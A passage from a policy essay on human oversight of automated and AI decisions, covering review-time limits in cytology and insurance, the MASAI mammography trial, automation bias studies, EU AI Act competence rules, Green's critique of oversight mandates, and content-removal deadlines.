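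The weights can still permit too much work. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three screeners who used the 2003 machine as their average workload rose from 87 to 118 slides a day. Their time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes, and the share of slides they examined in full fell from 25% to 20%. The share they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Detection of the most serious precancerous changes also fell, from 0.9% to 0.7%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

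Under the FDA's weights, 118 slides count as about 83 if a fifth of them are examined in full. The screeners spent 6.7 hours a day at the microscope, and the limit for that time is about 84. On average, then, they would have complied with the law while finding a fifth fewer abnormalities. One reason they found fewer may be that a full examination triples a slide's weight, so the busiest screeners have the most to gain from skipping it.

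Gutierrez described a proposal to replace the fixed weights with personal ones, which the machine would update every few weeks from each screener's record. If the updates reflected only speed, a screener who began to rush would be allowed to read even more slides.

The FDA has since applied the weight of one half to a newer system, in which AI selects images of suspicious cells and shows them in a gallery, so a screener may review up to 200 cases a day. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a study of 12 screeners using the system, conducted by Hologic, its manufacturer. The screeners' median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds and were almost unrelated to the share of abnormal cases they found. The slowest screener found 98% of abnormal cases but correctly cleared only 73% of normal ones, while the fastest found 92%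 and cleared 94%.

These results don't contradict those of Elsheikh and colleagues. Hologic compared different people who each worked at their own pace, and the faster screeners may simply have been more skilled, whereas Elsheikh and colleagues studied the same people as they sped up. About a third of the cases in Hologic's study were also abnormal, which probably kept the screeners more alert than a normal day's work would. A law that raises the minimum time makes the same people slow down, so the study by Elsheikh and colleagues is the better guide to its effects, even though it included only three screeners.

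### One radiologist or two

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists customarily read each mammogram, an input norm that doubles the reading time. In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden tested whether every woman needs the second reader. AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Women in the comparison group had the usual two readers and no AI.

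The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's mammogram has been cleared and before her next one is due. Some of these cancers grow quickly after the screening, but radiologists missed others. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers.

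The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI was not worse by more than a margin they had chosen beforehand, and they did. Screening found a significantly higher share of cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, where it found 73.8%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

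Radiologists had 44% fewer readings with AI-supported mammography screening, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Double reading for 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings. A 44% reduction leaves 112,000, enough to give every woman one reader and about one in eight a second. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, conclude that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening.

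If a law had required two readers for every mammogram, hospitals could not have adopted the trial's method, however good the results. But the trial supports a smaller change than its workload figure might suggest. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial provides no evidence for letting software clear women without a radiologist. It also tested only one system in one country's screening programme. A weaker system might give a dangerous cancer a low score, and then only one radiologist would read that mammogram.

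The researchers had to wait for cancers to appear, but a platform could run a comparable trial in weeks. It could randomly assign flagged posts to one reviewer with AI or to two reviewers without it, then have experts grade a sample of decisions from each group. A regulator could accept a good result as grounds for relaxing a review requirement.

### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. Internal documents showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. A computer program let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading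 them*.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. ProPublica also found that one doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Working on nothing else for 160 hours, the doctor could have spent an average of 9.6 seconds on each claim. Even without a record of review times, a reader could therefore tell from the number of decisions that the doctor could not have read the files.

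Two Cigna members sued in California, arguing that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it used the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The members' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the 1.2-second figure but cites ProPublica for it, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm it.

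Cigna's defence has some force. If a claim contains a code that the policy plainly doesn't cover, a doctor may add nothing by reading the patient's history, and a fast denial may be correct. So although the 1.2 seconds don't show how many denials were wrong, they show that no doctor reviewed the medical facts, which matters if the law promises patients such a review.

According to Becker's, many states already required medical directors to review patient files. Newer laws make the duty more explicit. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only physicians and other competent licensed professionals, not software, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time. An authority that suspects a doctor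 of merely clicking through cases has to prove it, and records of the time spent are probably its best evidence.

A very low minimum, perhaps ten seconds, would make reviews shorter than that easy to prosecute without slowing down anyone who reads the files. It would not guarantee careful work. According to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American physicians' group, dashboards at the health insurer Cigna in early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do these cases well in that time.

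### Time pressure and wrong advice from AI

Experiments can test more directly whether people with less time miss more of a machine's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

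The researchers measured reliance by comparing how far each expert's final answer had moved from their first answer with how far it remained from the AI's. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI suggest 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

The experts gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown. In each condition, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a genetic test. When the experts gave in, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. That difference is suggestive at best, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition.

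AI also reduced the effect of time pressure on the experts' accuracy. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. A platform that gives its reviewers good software may therefore improve their average accuracy even while hurrying them, but the reviewers come to rely more on the software they are supposed to check.

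Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown differs from the ordinary pressure of a long queue. They also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. When people had little time, they relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others. The effect seems to depend on the task, perhaps on how long it takes to check the machine's answer.

Giving people more time may not help if they spend it poorly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI prediction with people who also read an explanation by a language model. The most persuasive explanations made people much slower but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. People who read explanations relied on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong. They may have spent the extra time absorbing the AI's argument instead of examining the evidence.

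In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over decisions with higher stakes but deferred to wrong advice more often. The increase in deference was only a trend. People may take longer because they are unsure, so long review times in a log could come from a team that struggles with its cases as easily as from one that checks them well.

### How firms can evade a time rule

Reviewers can easily meet a minimum review time by waiting. Suppose the law requires two minutes for each post, and the imaginary platform's 500 reviewers decide in ten seconds and then leave the post on the screen. They would get through 90,000 posts a day and sit idle for 2,750 of their 3,000 hours. Software could check whether they scroll or click, but reviewers would soon learn to do that while they wait.

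Rules based on average review time leave even more room for evasion. A platform can report an average of one minute if reviewers spend seven minutes on a tenth of the posts and 20 seconds on the rest. It can also raise the average by giving reviewers long, harmless videos to play. If the law instead requires people to see a certain share of posts, the easiest way to comply is to send them simple cases, such as near-copies of known spam, and leave the difficult ones to software. Inspectors could catch much of this by looking at how review times vary within each language and type of post.

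A limit on cases per day depends on what counts as a case. A platform could treat a whole conversation with 40 replies as one case, just as laboratories once counted slides in whichever way suited them. Employers can also turn a limit into a quota. Moriarty told Paxton of rumours that some laboratories had told screeners to finish 200 slides before they could go home. The screeners could take as many hours as they needed, so the laboratories would technically have obeyed the limit.

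### When extra time stops helping

Extra review time stops improving accuracy at some point. Elsheikh (2012), a literature review for the federal committee that Gutierrez later addressed, found that workload did not affect accuracy below 60 slides a day (eight minutes a slide). Above about 100 slides a day, screeners could miss more serious abnormalities. Among laboratories that used software to work faster, those that became more accurate had sped up only modestly, and those that reached 140 to 160 slides a day did not become more accurate.

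Content moderation has no comparable figures. A reviewer may need five seconds for a pornographic image and ten minutes for a threat that depends on local politics. More time helps only if reviewers have the training to recognise an error and the authority to correct it. A deadline for each case can cancel the benefit by making them hurry.

Extra time reduces the number of decisions that people can check, even where it makes each decision better. Suppose software makes errors on 2% of the imaginary platform's 200,000 posts, or 4,000 posts. The table assumes that the platform picks posts for review at random, and that its 500 reviewers notice half of the errors they see if they spend 20 seconds on each post, 70% if they spend a minute and 75% if they spend two minutes.

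| Time per post | Posts reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 minute | 180,000 | 3,600 | 2,520 |
| 2 minutes | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,350 |

A two-minute minimum would improve reviewers' decisions on the posts they see, but it would nearly halve the number of errors they catch compared with one minute per post. The reduction is smaller if the platform can tell where its software is likely to be wrong. If the 90,000 most doubtful posts contained 80% of the errors, reviewers would catch 2,400 errors by spending two minutes on each post. They could catch at most 2,800 by reviewing 180,000 posts for one minute each, and only if those posts contained every error.

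The best minimum depends on how quickly reviewers' accuracy improves as they spend longer on a post. A platform can measure this by mixing posts that experts have already graded into the ordinary queue and randomly varying how long reviewers have for each one.

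## Competence and authority requirements for people who oversee AI

Reviewers need skill and authority as well as time. The EU's AI Act regulates who the overseers are and what they must be able to do, but it sets no general headcount or review time. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, including systems for hiring, education, policing, border control and the courts. Content moderation isn't on the list, so the rules wouldn't cover the imaginary platform's classifiers, but they would cover software the platform used to choose among job applicants.

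### What providers and deployers must do

The act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
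- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank that scores loan applications with AI would have to pick someone who understands lending, train that person on the system, and let them reject a score. The article does not specify qualifications, hours of training or a maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

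*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes subject experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who have learned to detect AI failures. A loan officer may see that a score is too low for a farmer with a seasonal income, but may not realise that a sudden run of high scores points to a broken data feed. The act's competence requirement seems to allow either kind of expert.

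Formal authority to override an AI system may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers have real authority only if overriding the system doesn't harm their careers when managers measure throughput. A loan officer with a weekly target loses time with every override, because rejecting a score takes longer than accepting it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias between providers and deployers. Providers have to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it, and deployers set the caseloads and targets that can make the bias worse.

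### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification software identifies people by their faces or other physical features, usually from a distance. Under the act, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

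The value of the second reviewer depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose the software produces 100 matches, of which 90 are false, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the true matches and 10% of the false ones.

| Who confirms | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Two people, independently | 8.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
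| Two people, the second copying the first | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The word "separately" in the rule is essential. Even two people who never speak to each other may make the same mistake if both see the same high score from the software. But independent checking misses slightly more of the true matches.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 keeps a weaker safeguard for police searches of recorded material, which bars officers from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. One person's confirmation might satisfy that requirement.

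### Later start dates and an unfinished standard

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses that the act lists directly, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU enacted the delay in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that late technical standards contributed to the delay.

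The amendment also weakened a broader duty concerning staff knowledge. Firms that provide or use any AI system previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment kept the stricter wording on overseers of high-risk systems, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

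A technical standard could make "necessary competence" more precise. The law presumes that firms following a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, comply with the requirements it covers. The German standards body DIN published the European draft on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list includes sections on testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers and training material, and on the competence and independence of people who review biometric matches. Another section covers systems where real-time intervention is not technically possible.

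Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that in October 2026 the Commission cited its first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management rather than human oversight. Until the oversight standard is ready, firms have to rely on guidance such as that from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

Standards bodies will thus settle much of what the law means by competence, and outsiders may struggle to follow their work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these bodies write the standards.

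### Qualified staff and resources in other EU rules

The DSA requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions, which may not be left entirely to software. The act doesn't define "appropriately qualified", and for a complaint about a joke in Hungarian, a good command of the language may be more useful than a law degree. The word "supervision" is also loose enough that a platform could let software answer thousands of complaints, have one qualified person check a few, and argue that this person supervised them all.

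Developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models, can sign a voluntary EU code of practice. It covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on who manages those risks. A developer that signs must decide who oversees the risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. It must then give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

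Computing power is an unusual item in a rule on oversight, but even a well-qualified safety team can't test a large model without it. The code leaves open how much is appropriate, so a developer could name every responsible person and still give them too little to work with.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

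An agency can avoid the restrictions on fully automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Officials with discretion have real power, but Green finds that they often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green divides meaningful oversight into the power to override the software, an understanding of how it works, and enough independence to weigh other evidence. Article 14 contains versions of all three. In the studies Green cites, explanations led people to trust algorithms more, even when the algorithms were wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

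The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight makes bad software politically acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, it raises the concerns about error and bias that led the court to require discretion.

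Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the detective who used it.

I think Green is right about the incentives but underestimates what overseers can do. Green cites an evaluation which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

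### When overriding makes decisions worse

An overseer can correct the software's errors but can also reverse its correct decisions. Let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly reverses. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Oversight reduces errors only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce. This means (1 − *e*)*w* must be smaller than *ec*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the overseer wrongly reverses. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and the overseer corrects half of those errors, *w* has to stay below about 1%. If the overseer wrongly reverses 3% of correct decisions, the error rate rises from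 2% to 3.9%.

If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 0.5%, the same overseer has to keep *w* below about 0.25%. A person who was competent enough last year may therefore make the new system worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem, that people find it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable. They are most needed in rare cases that call for skill and familiarity, but automation gives them little practice at either. A law that requires training only once would not account for this.

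The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed match, an overseer who rejects many true matches may still be worth having.

### Professionals advised by a biased system

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or to lend to.

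The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

Those who used AI also saw how much weight it gave each characteristic. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These users had an explanation, a warning and complete authority to override the AI, which is much of what Article 14 requires.

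The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was biased, as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The AI's bias affected whom the professionals chose, but not because they followed its advice blindly. They often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion.

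The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, and they didn't risk a discrimination lawsuit. But the 13 who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. Giving overseers the authority to override an AI seems to do little good unless they are also told what to use it for.

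### Expertise, training and the order of work

Other experiments suggest that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among such experts. This count ignores the size of each study, but it supports requiring overseers to know the subject. It also weakens the parts of Green's argument that rely on lay participants.

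Experts are not immune, however, as the time-pressure experiment with pathology experts showed.

The case for training is less certain. Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias but cites research finding that it can't eliminate the bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong, which seems sensible because people who have seen only correct outputs haven't practiced rejecting wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of oversight methods and concludes that it is hard to help people judge the output of an AI they know is usually but not always right.

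Changing the order of work may help more. Green notes that people can make better use of an algorithm if they have to reach a preliminary decision before they see its advice. An inspector could confirm from the software's log that they did so, which is easier than checking whether a training course changed anyone's judgement. But this method takes longer, because the overseer has to work through every case before seeing the software's recommendation.

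Improvements can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. The effect of training would need to be measured months later as well as when the course ends.

### Evidence before deployment

Green would still let governments use algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to use in high-stakes decisions. It would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start until it had approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would not be approved, whatever oversight the agency promised.

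A basic test of an oversight team need not be expensive. An agency could mix 300 decisions that the software got right and 100 that it got wrong into the team's ordinary work over several weeks. If the team reversed none of the 300 correct decisions, the agency could be 95% confident that *w*, the share of correct decisions the team reverses, was below about 1%. It could use the 100 errors to estimate *c*, the share of errors the team corrects, to within about ten percentage points. With these figures and the software's own error rate, the agency could judge whether the team reduced errors.

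The test requires cases with known answers, and some fields have few. Nobody can observe whether a rejected job applicant would have done well, or whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance testing under the AI Act will probably range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a bank's overseers have training certificates and an override button, but not that they catch errors. The act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system could support either approach, so a standard that made firms test their actual overseers would bring the EU much closer to Green's proposal.

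Requiring evidence could also block useful software. Suppose officials working alone get 10% of cases wrong, while software with an overseer who never changes its output gets 5% wrong. Green's rule would still block the software because there is no evidence that the oversight works. If the law allowed it, the agency would do better to stop presenting the overseer as a safeguard and defend the software on its own record.

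### Responsibility without better accuracy

Accuracy is only one reason to put a person in charge. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to hear about circumstances the software ignored, give reasons and reverse the decision. Green acknowledges the argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

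*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to a person's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood and could influence it. A named overseer who meets both conditions may be worth having even if the error rate stays the same, because the organisation can't blame the machine and the person harmed knows who is responsible for the decision.

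The Detroit detective meets these conditions poorly. Detectives can refuse to act on a match, but they don't choose the software or decide how the department uses it. A rule meant to secure responsibility should therefore also name a senior manager with the power to withdraw the system. The code for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers to assign ownership of each risk. An agency that defends its overseers on these grounds has given up the claim that they make the software more accurate, so it can't also cite them as a reason to use software that is often wrong.

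## Deadlines for removing content

When regulators set requirements for reviewers' output, they usually set a time limit, because an inspector can calculate the delay from the platform's log without judging the post. Outsiders can also measure how quickly a platform responds, as they do in the EU's monitoring of hate-speech notices.

### When the clock starts

Three well-known deadlines differ in how many hours they allow, what event starts the clock, and who judges the content.

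| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who judges the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), largely replaced by the DSA in 2024 | A user's complaint | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise usually seven days | The platform |
| EU regulation on terrorist content, in force since 2022 | A removal order from a national authority | One hour | The authority |
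| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal rules took effect in May 2026 | A valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | The platform, relying largely on the requester's statement |

NetzDG let platforms take longer than seven days if a decision depended on disputed facts or if they referred a difficult case to an approved independent body. The DSA replaced the fixed limits with requirements to act "expeditiously" on illegal content and to decide on notices in a "timely" manner.

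The EU's one-hour limit requires the least judgement from the platform, although it looks the harshest. An authority has already decided that the material is terrorist content, and the platform only has to carry out the order. If the authority is wrong, the platform or the person who posted the material can challenge the order in court. The limit also indirectly regulates staffing, because an order can arrive at any hour and somebody has to be ready to act on it.

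The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person in them, including realistic AI forgeries. Once a platform receives a valid removal request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent.

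Because a request must be "valid", a platform could reject one that lacks a signature, and the 48 hours would start only when the person tried again. A confusing form would therefore help a platform meet its deadline. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people whose intimate images others had shared, and concluded in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* that the way platforms handle reports adds to the harm.

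### Enforcement of the 48-hour rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. When enforcement began on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to submit them. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties.

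On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose software turns photographs of clothed people into nude images. It said the companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. Failing to offer one is much easier to prove than a missed deadline, because an inspector only has to check for a request form.

In its guidance for businesses, the FTC tells platforms to accept removal requests from people without an account, and recommends that they give each request a number and explain any refusal. This addresses the weakness in the deadline, because a victim with a numbered request can show when the 48 hours began. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

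None of these steps penalised a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. The 15-year prison sentence reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) was for a range of cybercrimes that also included threats of violence. That case involved the act's separate criminal section, which covers people who publish or threaten to publish such images, not platforms that miss the deadline.

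### How long illegal posts stay online

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the time from posting to removal. It used about 513,000 decisions from 2024 in the DSA's public database, in which five platforms cited illegal content as their reason for acting. It excluded X because the platform's data looked suspicious.

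They summarised each platform's delays with a curve in which the share of posts still online after *t* days is

*P*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the average delay. A larger *τ* means that posts stay up for longer.

| Platform | Decisions | Average delay (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
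| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

By this formula, 85% of the illegal posts that TikTok eventually removed were still up after a day, as were 97% of those that Facebook removed. The real delays were probably longer than those in the table, because the curve gives too little weight to posts that stayed up for a very long time.

The comparison between platforms is less reliable. Copyright cases make up 92% of YouTube's decisions, and a film company may complain about a video that has been online for years. YouTube's average for hate speech was only 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their removals to their own rules rather than the law, so the study covers a small and perhaps unusual part of their work.

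### What delay does to exposure

Researchers can't ethically leave illegal posts online to see how far they spread, so Truong and colleagues simulated the spread. Their model has 10,006 accounts connected by about 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter. At each step, an account may write a post, share one from its feed or do nothing, and it is more likely to share posts that are recent, popular and appealing. About 1% of new posts are illegal. The platform has the same chance of removing each illegal post at every step, and the researchers set that chance to produce the average delay they wanted to test. A removed post disappears from every feed.

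They ran the model 70 times without any removals and 70 times for each average delay, from two hours to 739 days. When the average was under nine hours, removal cut the prevalence of illegal posts, the number of times users saw them and the number of users who saw any by roughly 95% or more. At an average of one day, the two measures of exposure fell by only about 60%. When the average exceeded 46 days, removal made almost no difference to prevalence.

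With an average delay of one day, 37% of posts in the model would still be online after 24 hours and would keep collecting views. A platform that always met a deadline of 24 hours from posting would do better than 60%.

The model leaves out some things that matter for policy. It gives every illegal post the same chance of removal, however many people have seen it. A platform that finds its most popular illegal posts first could therefore prevent much more exposure than its average delay suggests. The model also omits recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which supply much of what people watch on TikTok, and it assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. The early hours still seem likely to matter most on a real platform, but the exact thresholds could easily be different.

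Late removal also has value that the model doesn't include. A woman whose former partner posted a nude photograph of her two months ago still benefits if her next employer can't find it.

### The delay before anybody complains

Platforms act on notices quickly. Truong and colleagues cite transparency reports for 2024, most of which give a median time from notice to action of under 24 hours. In Germany and Austria, which then had deadlines, platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours in 2022. Much of the long delay in the database must therefore occur before anyone flags the post, and none of the three deadlines covers that period.

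Suppose somebody posts a threat in Hungarian on the imaginary platform, a user reports it ten days later, and a reviewer removes it after 20 hours. The platform has met a 24-hour deadline, although the threat was online for 260 hours. If lawmakers shortened the deadline to one hour, the threat would still be online for 241 hours, only 7% less.

Starting the clock when a user posts would close this gap, but platforms would then have to check every post, and EU law forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Truong and colleagues propose the smaller change of making platforms record when each post appeared, when they detected it or received notice of it, and when they removed it. A regulator could then see whether a platform is slow to find illegal posts or slow to act on them. A deadline addresses only slow action, while better classifiers and more reviewers who read Hungarian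 might help a platform find illegal posts sooner.

### Two ways to report a nude image to X

A deadline can still change what a platform does with the reports it receives. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Michigan experiment that compared two kinds of report on X. The researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 images as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

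X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the 25 reported under its nudity policy within three weeks (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Chance can't explain a difference that large, although with only 25 reports under the nudity policy, X's true removal rate for such reports could have been as high as about 11%.

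American copyright law explains much of the contrast. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from damages claims. At the time, X faced no similar federal penalty for ignoring a report under its own nudity policy. Qiwei Li, who led the study, concludes that X responds to legal pressure rather than to its stated policies.

The threat of liability may not be the whole explanation. Copyright notices follow a legal format and include a sworn statement, so staff can process them almost mechanically, whereas reports under the nudity policy require them to judge whether the person consented. The experiment also covers only one platform. But even a difficult judgement doesn't usually take more than three weeks, and X did nothing about any of the 25 images in that time.

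The experiment supports penalties more clearly than fixed deadlines. The copyright law that produced removals within 25 hours sets no fixed deadline and only requires platforms to act expeditiously. Fear of being sued may make a platform act quickly even without a fixed limit, and a platform may ignore a 48-hour limit if it expects no penalty. Now that the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies, repeating the experiment would show whether X treats reports of intimate images as seriously as copyright claims.

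### Removing whenever in doubt

The main objection to deadlines is that a platform risks a fine for leaving an illegal post up too long, but usually risks only annoying a user if it deletes a legal one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act writes this imbalance into law by protecting platforms that remove an image in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful, even if it turns out to be lawful.

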